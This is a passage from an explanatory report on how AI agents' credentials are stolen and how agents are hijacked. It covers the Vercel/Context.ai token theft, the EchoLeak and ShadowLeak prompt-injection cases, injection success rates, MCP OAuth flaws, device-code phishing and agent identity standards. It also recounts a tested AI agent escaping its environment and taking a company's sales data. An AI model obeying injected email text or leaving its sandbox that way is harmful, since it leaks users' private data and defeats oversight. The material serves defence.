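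Trend Micro first dated the original compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months before the disclosure. It later corrected the date to February 2026, which shortens that to about two months, and apologized for overstating how many customer secrets the attacker could read.

The most important delay was in Context.ai's discovery of the stolen tokens. By its own account, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate in March, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment. It did not learn about the stolen tokens until April 19, through information from Vercel and some further investigation of its own. Closing the environment removed Context.ai's copies of the tokens but not the thief's, which Google would have kept accepting until they expired or someone revoked them.

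Context.ai does not say whether the attacker used a short-lived access token or a refresh token. A refresh token works only with the application's client secret, but a vendor's server needs both, so an intruder there may be able to copy them.

The two companies also emphasize different causes. Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of a third-party tool. Context.ai replies that Vercel was not its customer, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant a consumer product broad access to company data. These accounts are compatible. The theft would have done Vercel little harm if the employee had not granted that access, which had apparently caused no trouble before the theft.

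The fifth stage remains partly unexplained, because permission to read mail and files does not by itself let anyone log in to another company's systems. Trend Micro lists several ways the attacker could have got from the Workspace account into Vercel, including single sign-on and credentials found in the employee's mail or files, but Vercel has not disclosed which one the attacker used.

Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value later. Vercel left this setting off by default, and the attacker read variables that customers had not marked. Trend Micro describes these variables in one place as unencrypted, but Vercel says the attacker decrypted them. The result for customers was the same, because the attacker was inside Vercel's systems, which could decrypt the stored values.

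Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them nine days earlier about a leaked API key, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach at that point. If the report is accurate, someone had exposed at least one stolen key before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

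Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. It closed the incident on October 16, 2026, almost six months after disclosing it. Vercel warned that the attack on Context.ai's application could have affected hundreds of users at many organizations.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers because they moved so quickly and knew Vercel's systems so well. Vercel has published no technical evidence for this, and ordinary scripts can also work fast.

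### Other companies that hold the keys

A user may not know which company stores a token. Context.ai connected its agents to users' applications through another, unnamed service. Hyperagent, an agent product, used a company called Composio for the same purpose. On May 21, 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* reports that the breach affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' OAuth tokens for GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. Hyperagent's own systems were not involved, but its customers had to check their accounts.

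Attackers can also steal credentials from hosting companies. The vendor of Ana's assistant has to store its client secret and API keys somewhere, and many developers keep them in environment variables. In the fall of 2026, attackers read such variables at several hosting companies within two weeks.

At Railway, the attacker combined several exploits, moved between systems and decrypted variables belonging to at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. The first exploit came at 07:28 UTC on October 20, and Railway's engineers learned of the intruder six and a half hours later, at 13:58, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026).

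Northflank told its customers on October 30 to replace all their secrets and to assume the attackers had decrypted every environment variable. Some customers had already found unauthorized use of their AI API keys. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) gives a timeline in which Northflank's engineers reviewed a security alert within a minute and made their first network change 18 minutes later. But Northflank had not explained how the attackers got in, so the timeline doesn't show how long they had access before the alert.

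Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and agents for developers, followed on November 1. Its chief technology officer reports in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customer organizations. Trigger.dev blocked the exploit and emailed instructions to the account owners.

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), published on November 4, grouped two of these breaches with a third at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Two days later, WorkOS announced that its case was different: an AI agent that a security researcher was testing had escaped its test environment and entered an internal WorkOS sales tool. The agent had no stolen token. It got in because the tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for use on their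 own machines.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* dates the agent's first access to October 25. The agent had retrieved customer contact details and summaries of sales calls in bulk by the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on October 30. The researcher came forward and confirmed that the data had been deleted. The incident was a case of weak credentials rather than theft, but WorkOS still had to replace the credentials for the services connected to the tool.

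### Application secrets on public websites

Developers sometimes publish code on GitHub that contains a client secret. Anyone who finds the secret can use it until the owner replaces it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers now have AI agents search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The agents then use those applications to act inside the organizations that own them.

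A thief with only the client secret could not open Ana's mailbox, because that also requires a code or refresh token issued with her approval. But when an application signs in under its own identity, the secret may be enough, and no user is present to supply a second factor. The thief then has all of the application's permissions, which may cover every mailbox in a company.

David Jones (2026) reported in Cybersecurity Dive that the attacks Microsoft observed began on October 28, 2026. Someone at a single internet address was signing in to several organizations with leaked application credentials that still worked. The attackers took data from one company's file storage and from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys, and also used the company's AI services.

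Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes an intrusion from Microsoft's report in which an AI agent was already taking data from a key vault five minutes after it started its search. When one batch of its requests failed for a technical reason, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. The article is sponsored by GitGuardian, which sells products for finding leaked secrets, but the five-minute figure comes from Microsoft's investigation.

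A company that replaced a leaked secret within a day might once have escaped harm, but five minutes is too short for a person to read a warning and act on it. However, the five minutes do not include the time the secret was public before the search, when the owner could still have replaced it.

### Why victims notice late

In most of these cases, the thief entered the final service with a valid credential. Google and Salesforce had issued the tokens, Microsoft had registered the applications, and METR's model provider recognized METR's key. Many security systems look for signs of someone trying to get in, such as a series of wrong passwords or a failed second factor, but a valid credential produces no failed login. As Trend Micro notes, an OAuth token also keeps working when the user changes their password, and companies rarely review an application once someone has approved it.

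The earlier break-ins were more varied, involving malware, software flaws and a login that had switched itself off. Some of these could have triggered an alarm at Salesloft or Context.ai, which stored the credentials, but the data was at their customers.

The time that passed before anyone noticed or acted ranged from hours to weeks.

| Incident | Theft or misuse began | Someone noticed or acted | Interval |
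|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | August 8, 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on August 20 | 12 days |
| Drift's Gmail tokens | August 9, 2025 | Google confirmed the misuse on August 28 | 19 days |
| METR's API key | March 2026 | After three weeks of use | About 3 weeks |
| Context.ai's tokens | March 2026 | Context.ai learned of the theft on April 19 | At least 19 days |
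| Railway's customer variables | October 20, 2026, 07:28 UTC | Engineers found the intruder at 13:58 UTC | 6.5 hours |
| WorkOS's internal tool | October 25, 2026 | An employee noticed on October 30 | 5 days |

The intervals are not strictly comparable because some end at discovery and others at a public step that may have come later. The list also overrepresents successful attacks, because companies seldom announce that they have blocked a stolen token, although Okta did.

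Victims who have explained how they detected a theft usually noticed something the thieves did after getting in. The WorkOS employee saw heavy traffic, and Northflank's customers saw AI usage they did not recognize. METR's normal usage, however, was so high that three weeks of theft did not stand out. A thief who read a few of Ana's messages each day through her own assistant would be even harder to detect.

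Late discovery also makes the investigation harder. Trend Micro says that Google Workspace keeps OAuth activity logs for six months by default on many subscriptions. Vercel's investigators were within that period, but if the attacker had been inside for 22 months, as Trend Micro first estimated, the records of how the token was first used would probably have been gone.

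## How can an agent be turned against its user without any theft?

An attacker who cannot steal Ana's tokens can still email her and try to use prompt injection to make her assistant a confused deputy. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material the agent reads rather than from its user. The attacker never logs in to anything or takes Ana's password, cookies or tokens.

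### Why the mail service cannot tell the difference

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to prepare her for a meeting with a supplier. It searches her mail for the supplier's name, then for the contract, then for messages about prices. For each search, Gmail can check that Google issued the token to this application, that it has not expired, and that its scopes cover reading mail. If the assistant ran the third search only because a stranger's email contained an instruction to look for prices, Gmail would receive the same request with the same token, and every check would still pass.

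Ana's approval does not show whether she wanted a particular request, because it covers an application and a list of permissions, not individual requests. An ordinary access token does not record the sentence that led the model to make a request, and neither stronger authentication nor a more detailed log entry would reveal the stranger's role.

Google can often identify who sent an email, but the assistant can't simply ignore instructions from everyone except Ana. She may tell it to do whatever her manager's latest message asks, which makes the manager's text a legitimate instruction. A request to forward the contract could be routine in one email and an attack in another. To tell them apart, the assistant has to work out what Ana wanted, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

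Email makes this worse because anyone who knows Ana's address can put text in her mailbox, even though her login controls who can read it.

### Three conditions for losing data

Private data can leak in this way when an agent has access to it, reads text that an outsider can influence, and can send information out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had seen attacks exploit it in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak but makes the agent less useful to Ana.

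Without private data, the assistant has nothing to leak. It could still research suppliers on the web, but it could not read her mail or the wiki, which is what she wanted it for. Her company could connect fewer accounts or exclude the personnel files. An attacker could then get less, but the assistant would still have access to private data, since the remaining mail is private.

Keeping out untrusted text would mean limiting the assistant to material that only trusted people can write. This is feasible for a company wiki that only employees edit, although they also paste in text from elsewhere. It hardly works for a mailbox, because much of Ana's work is answering people outside the company. Shared files and calendar invitations can also contain text from outsiders.

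If Ana mainly wants answers, she loses less by removing the assistant's ability to send information out. She would have to send replies herself, and the assistant could not combine her mail with a web search. But it is hard to find every way information can get out. A read-only Gmail permission stops the assistant from sending mail through Gmail, but an assistant that can open web pages can still pass information to a website in its request for a page. Google controls only what the assistant does in Gmail, so a company that reviews each connector separately may approve two that are unsafe only in combination.

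Some attacks don't need all three conditions. An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can delete files could destroy Ana's work without sending anything out, and a misled assistant could give her a false answer. The three conditions describe attacks that leak confidential data, the kind researchers have demonstrated most often.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this data by sending an employee one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the victim did not have to click anything, and the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context, the material the model works from when it answers.

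*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack as remote and unauthenticated, so the attacker needed no account at the victim's company. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft already ran, which was meant to recognize injected instructions.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported the vulnerability, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

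### ShadowLeak

A few months later, researchers at the security company Radware, led by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, found a similar flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material and then writes a report. *ShadowLeak* describes how, if a user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing, one email could make the agent take personal details from other messages and send them to an attacker's server. The user only had to ask for research that covered the inbox.

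Radware demonstrated this with Gmail and expected it to work with other connected sources, including Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and GitHub. The user saw no sign of the leak. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own network and laptops had nothing to inspect. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the data left through the application on the user's side.

The agent recognized Radware's first attempts as malicious and refused. If the researchers had stopped after two attempts, they would have concluded that the agent was safe. Later attempts worked only some of the time, and the researchers kept revising the email until the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

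Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. Radware says OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. Radware found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### The ChatGPT flaw of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of another security company, published a finding by Alexey Bukhteyev that also involved Gmail connected to ChatGPT. The untrusted text could come from a shared conversation the victim opened, a customized version of ChatGPT set up by an attacker, or a prompt the victim pasted in from elsewhere, rather than from an email. When the victim then asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and also retrieved mail for the attacker.

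ChatGPT runs code in isolated environments that cannot connect to the internet or to each other. Bukhteyev found that environments belonging to different accounts could still exchange data through an internal service they all used. This let the mail go from the victim's ChatGPT account to the attacker's without leaving OpenAI's systems, so a list of approved outside websites would not have stopped it.

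The attacker needed no stolen password and could reach whatever the victim had already connected, which might include Drive, Teams or GitHub, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). The only visible sign, a label saying that ChatGPT had talked to Gmail, appeared too late for the victim to refuse, according to Divya (2026) in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*. Check Point calls an agent in this position a "coerced insider". TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the model need not be malicious, only persuaded to misuse its legitimate access.

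OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use, and the channel was closed by the time Check Point published. *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026), a post from the same day by the security company Security Arsenal, reports no known abuse.

This repair closed one route for data to leave, but it did not make the model better at recognizing an outsider's instruction. Other researchers' findings suggest that such routes are hard to list in advance. On December 16, 2025, OpenAI patched another flaw in ChatGPT's connections to outside services, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from the same isolated environments to the public internet. Counting ShadowLeak, outside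 researchers found at least four ways to get private data out of ChatGPT in little more than a year.

None of the three main cases has a known victim, whereas the thefts from Drift, Context.ai and METR did damage. On the public record, stolen credentials are therefore the larger problem so far. But the comparison is uneven, because a stolen token may show up in a log as a login from an unfamiliar place, while a misled assistant connects from its usual servers under its usual name. Microsoft and OpenAI can search their own records for signs of such attacks, but their customers mostly cannot.

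### How often do attacks succeed?

The largest public test was a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and several AI companies. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and give a final answer that met certain conditions, such as not revealing to the user what had happened. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded, about 3% of the total. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

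Those rates count single attempts by skilled people. An attacker who can write to Ana repeatedly has better odds. The figures below show how much the odds improve against Claude Opus 4.6. They come from VentureBeat's summary of the system card (a published report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic released in February 2026. "Safeguards" are protections added around the model.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
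|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The same model was therefore very safe in one setting and unsafe in another. A single figure for a model is a poor guide to Ana's risk unless the test behind it resembles what her assistant does. Working in a browser is more like the computer task than the coding task.

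Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. In a Gray Swan test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time with ten attempts and about 99% with 100. The gap at 100 suggests that repeated attempts work in some situations but almost never in others.

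Later models did better on some of these tests. On coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, released in May, according to figures that the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario. But attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time when it ran without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's comparison of what AI companies publish.

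That comparison also shows why nobody can rank the main assistants. As of June 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published a single score for connectors, based on known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A score on known attacks is weak evidence of how well an assistant would resist a determined attacker, who will change an attack that fails, as Radware did.

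### Can training solve the problem?

AI companies now train their models on injection attempts, and the main argument for this defense is that results have improved within months. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. Even Willison (2026), long a critic of relying on the model for protection, accepts that this training seems to make attacks much harder. Another argument is that companies already accept a similar risk when they let employees read email, since people also fall for fraudulent messages.

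But the improvement has not been uniform. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, finds Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking injection and accuses Anthropic of putting a reassuring headline on the result. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic's card places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, which makes it better than one and worse than the other. A company that switches its assistant to a newer model therefore cannot assume it will resist injection better in every task. Mythos 5.1 was also relatively prone, in Anthropic's tests, to accepting claims of authorization it could not verify, which matters when an agent has to decide whose instructions to follow.

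Good test results cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Willison, commenting on a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Statistically, 6,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000. That limit applies only if future attacks resemble past ones, and an attacker with a better method could succeed more often. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", and compares it to scams and social engineering.

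An attack on a shared assistant is also easier to repeat than a scam, because a message that fools one employee may not fool the next. If 1,000 employees use the same assistant, a message that tricks it for one of them has a good chance of working for many others. Even at the competition's lowest success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who reached all 1,000 once would succeed with about five on average, and one compromised mailbox may be enough.

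The two positions disagree mainly about what a company should rely on. Training has clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, and there is no sign that the reduction has stopped. But an attacker can't use a permission that Ana never granted, however persuasive the email, and no published test shows that a model's judgment is as reliable. A small failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts replies for Ana to read, but one that can send her company's contracts to anyone needs limits that still hold when the model has been fooled.

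## How can an attacker pose as an agent, or as a service it trusts?

An attacker can impersonate either end of a connection that Ana's assistant makes. A hostile server can get the assistant to hand over credentials meant for another service. An attacker's program can also pose as one that Ana or a website trusts.

### A tool server that names the wrong login service

Suppose Ana connects her assistant to an MCP server it has never used, to look up train times. The assistant asks where to log in, and the server returns the address of an authorization server. This lets programs work together without prior arrangement, but it also gives an unfamiliar server control over where the assistant sends its credentials.

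The official MCP Python SDK, a library for building MCP clients and servers, did not always check that reply. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could name a login service that the attacker ran, or name the user's real login service but supply details that directed the credentials elsewhere. The client then sent the attacker its client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE proof, which is meant to make a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, showed in a test that an attacker could exchange these for a valid access token with all the application's permissions.

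Ana would have noticed nothing wrong, because she approved the login on the genuine page. An application that logs in under its own identity doesn't need a person's approval. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity in such applications and 6.5 in those where a person has to start the login.

The client did not check whether the login service named by the tool server was the one its credentials belonged to. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 added this check on September 7, 2026. The client now determines the expected login service before it fetches any details, and rejects details that name a different one. The security researcher's blog felixbillieres had described a flaw of this kind early that year, before any patch existed.

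If an application logs in under its own identity, installing the update is not enough. Its developer must also state which login service the credentials belong to, or the client will still follow the tool server's directions. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so a developer could update, see no warning and remain exposed. Developers should also clear stored registrations once, because older ones are not tied to a login service. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

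With the check in place, the assistant's secret goes only to the service it belongs to. The check does not show that the tool server is honest. A hostile server with a correct login can still keep whatever the assistant sends it, or return text containing a prompt injection.

### Applications that register themselves

An authorization server, in turn, must decide whether an application asking for access is the one it claims to be. The vendor of Ana's assistant registered with Google in advance. Advance registration is impractical for MCP, where a server may receive requests from many client programs that its developers have never heard of. The March 2025 version of the MCP specification therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program sends the authorization server its name and return address and immediately receives a client ID.

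An attacker can do the same, using a familiar name and a return address the attacker controls. If Ana follows the attacker's link and approves the request, the authorization code goes to the attacker.

Many MCP servers have allowed attackers to pose as an agent or a trusted service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Some let anonymous applicants register any return address, and others accepted unregistered client IDs. The researchers confirmed the flaws but did not use them to access real users' data.

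The 96.6% does not apply to MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose servers that support dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 that restricted access too tightly to test. Those 316 were probably better protected. But the 119 servers they tested were in real use, and the study led to nine entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

Registration can also fail when an MCP server connects the assistant to another service. The MCP server often issues tokens to many client programs but uses a single client ID with the service behind it. Because the ID is the same for every client, that service may not ask Ana for approval again if she approved the MCP server last month. A hostile client can then exploit her earlier approval, which Anthropic's security guidance for MCP treats as a confused deputy problem. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports flaws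 of this type at several well-known organizations, where one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over a user's account. To prevent this, the MCP server itself has to ask Ana to approve each new client and tie her answer to the browser session in which she gave it.

Since November 2025, the MCP specification has preferred another way of registering, called Client ID Metadata Documents.

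1. The vendor publishes a short document on its own website with the application's name and permitted return addresses.
2. The application uses the web address of that document as its client ID.
3. The authorization server fetches the document and rejects any return address that is not in it.
4. The consent screen can show Ana which domain stands behind the application.

This proves that whoever controls the domain has listed this application and return address, but that could be an attacker who bought a domain that looks like the vendor's. The protection is also weaker for an assistant installed on Ana's computer, because the return address points to her own machine, where another program could be waiting for the code. Under the specification, authorization servers should display an extra warning in such cases. Zhou and colleagues found servers that did not even show the return address.

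### Approving the attacker's login

An attacker needs none of these flaws if Ana approves an impostor's application on a genuine consent screen. Getting her to do so, for example by sending her a link, is called consent phishing.

Device-code phishing exploits a login method for televisions and other devices where typing a password is awkward. The device displays a short code, which its owner enters on the provider's website using a phone or computer. Once the owner logs in, the provider sends tokens to the device. In the attack, the attacker starts the login on their own device and sends the code to the victim with a pretext for entering it. The victim enters it on Microsoft's genuine page and completes the second factor as usual, and the attacker's device receives the tokens. WeLiveSecurity's *EvilTokens* (2026) explains that the attacker needs neither a stolen password nor a fake login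 page.

Attackers used this method widely in 2026. Davison (2026), in *Phishing campaign targets Microsoft authentication*, describes a campaign that the security company Kaspersky observed from early April to mid-May, with messages that looked like notices from a law firm. A criminal service called EvilTokens offered the attack to others, with AI to help write the messages. Ticong (2026), in *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes*, reports that Microsoft attributed more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at 10,000 organizations to the service. In September, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the service.

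Attackers kept using the method after that disruption. The security company Huntress found that in November, one operation had registered 468 false devices to 326 Microsoft accounts at 305 organizations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). After the victims entered the code, the attacker used the resulting tokens to add a device to each account. The device had its own long-lived credential, which gave access to mail and files and kept working after a password reset. Ofonagoro tells administrators that they have to remove the devices in *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing Campaign Hits 305 Organizations* (2026).

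These campaigns targeted people's accounts, not their agents, but an assistant would use the same mail and files. Agents may also make the pretext more convincing, because an assistant that runs on a remote server or in a text-only window has no browser of its own and may have a legitimate reason to ask Ana for such a login.

Better registration of applications would not have stopped the November operation, because the victims were signing in to one of Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft could verify who the victims were, but not that the program waiting for the tokens belonged to them. A security key that refuses to work on fake websites doesn't help either, since the website is real. A company can more reliably defend itself by blocking device-code logins for everyone except the few people and devices that need them, which it can do in Microsoft's Entra. Anyone not protected by such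 a block has to remember never to enter a code for a login they did not start.

### A platform that vouches for its programs

An impostor can also go directly to a service and pose as Ana's assistant. Some services don't check who is calling. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, and 40.55% of them allowed their tools to be used without authentication. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

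When a service does check its caller, the caller usually presents a stored secret, and attackers find such secrets in published code and on hosting companies' servers. Workload identity removes the need to store a secret, because the platform that runs a program (the "workload") confirms what that program is. The best-known system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). If Ana's company ran the assistant itself, the process would go roughly as follows.

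1. An administrator records what the assistant should look like to the platform, such as which machines it runs on and which packaged version of the software it uses.
2. When the assistant starts, it asks an identity service on the same platform for a credential. It does not need to present a password or key.
3. The identity service inspects the running program and compares it with the record.
4. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or signed token with the assistant's name in it.
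5. The assistant presents this to the company wiki, which checks that the company's identity service issued it. The assistant gets a new one before the old one expires.

The assistant's source code would no longer contain a secret for an attacker to copy. The wiki can also identify which copy of a program is calling, even if thousands are running at once. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that this method authenticates the container and not its contents. An assistant still has a valid certificate if an email has misled it or its developers made it malicious. An intruder who can run code inside the assistant's container may also be able to use its identity. The certificate doesn't show that the assistant is working for Ana either. That requires a token that names both of them.

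Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents for use with agents, and rated only this approach as ready for production. They grouped SPIFFE with WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The rating fits SPIFFE better. HashiCorp, for example, has built SPIFFE into Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, while parts of WIMSE's work were still drafts in 2026. One of these drafts, *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), describes how a program can sign each request it sends to another, so the request stays protected even if it passes through intermediaries.

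Most companies do not yet give their agents their own identity. At a joint meeting of WIMSE and the OAuth group in San Francisco in late 2026, participants were still discussing whether a client ID refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a helper for part of a task, and asks what a service needs to know about the helper.

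### Can a website tell whose agent is visiting?

Workload identity works only if both programs trust the same identity service, or use separate services that trust each other. A train company's website has no such arrangement with the vendor of Ana's assistant. Websites have traditionally identified a program by its internet address and by the name it gives, which any other program can copy. Addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them.

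Web Bot Auth replaces both with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works.

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at an address on its own website.
2. The agent signs its request to the train company with the private key. The signature covers at least the domain of the site it is visiting, and carries a creation time and an expiry time. The request also states where to find the public key.
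3. The train company's site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The site then applies its own policy to that vendor, and may allow, limit or block the request.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a given address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A criminal can publish a key on a new domain and sign every request correctly, because the signature only prevents them from using a known vendor's name.

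Someone who obtains a signed request may also be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the site's domain, it is valid for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to an IETF mailing list that the signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose, and proposed binding each one to the encrypted connection that carries it. The September 2026 draft includes neither this binding nor a way to revoke a stolen key. The vendor can remove the key from its website, but each site keeps accepting it until its own copy expires.

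The IETF's working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, but it is not yet a finished standard. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) shows that companies are already using it.

| Company | Use of Web Bot Auth by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's agent signs its requests |
| Google | Signs some requests from its agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from its agent service, AgentCore, with one key for the service |
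| Cloudflare | Checks signatures across its network |
| Vercel, Shopify and Stytch | Have released support for it |
| Visa and Mastercard | Have built systems for agents' payments on it with Cloudflare |

Google still advises websites to rely mainly on addresses and to treat signatures as additional evidence. Amazon's single key shows that a request came from its service but not which customer's agent sent it, so websites can't tell an honest customer from a dishonest one. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

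Signatures do not help a site recognize an agent that works in Ana's browser and looks like Ana. The site cannot infer anything from a missing signature, because most requests from ordinary people are also unsigned.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November 2026 position paper in which Cloudflare argued for identification. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, a website can see the agent but not the person using it, and the website bears the cost if someone disputes a purchase or abuses a password. A site that cannot tell agents apart, or tell apart the users of one agent, has to admit them all or block them all. Identification could reduce this exclusion. Cloudflare now lets sites use a scrambled identifier to act against a single user without shutting out everyone else who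 uses the same agent.

But sites can use it to exclude agents for reasons unrelated to security. Cloudflare gives customers the option to block agents only on pages that carry advertising. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some companies' business when it compares prices and buys something without its user ever seeing an advertisement. An online shop might turn away a well-behaved agent for this reason.

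Small developers may also struggle to get their agents recognized. Agent Community, a site for agent developers, calls Cloudflare's list of recognized agents both quality control and gatekeeping. To get on the list, a developer must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. An assistant that Ana's company built for 50 employees might never qualify, even if it signed its requests correctly. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells the filtering and one of its engineers is an author of the standard.

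Identifying an agent can also reveal information about its user. Flanagan describes someone asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer knowing. If several sites could link that agent's requests to one person, they could learn far more than which pages the person visited. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much they accept, without linking a request to a particular sender.

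A general requirement would also be hard to enforce. Honest vendors would comply, but an attacker with Ana's session cookie would still look like Ana. If sites used signatures mainly to turn agents away, even honest vendors would have a reason to move their agents into users' browsers, where nobody can recognize them.

Sites have the strongest reason to identify an agent when it tries to do something with consequences, such as making a payment or changing an account, because they may later need to establish who was responsible. They have less reason to do so when an agent only reads public pages, since limiting the number of requests prevents most of the harm without identifying anyone. Even for payments, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends also limiting the action itself, for example by capping spending or asking the customer again,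 because these limits still work when an agent provides no evidence of its identity.

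## How does access to one agent become access to an internal network?

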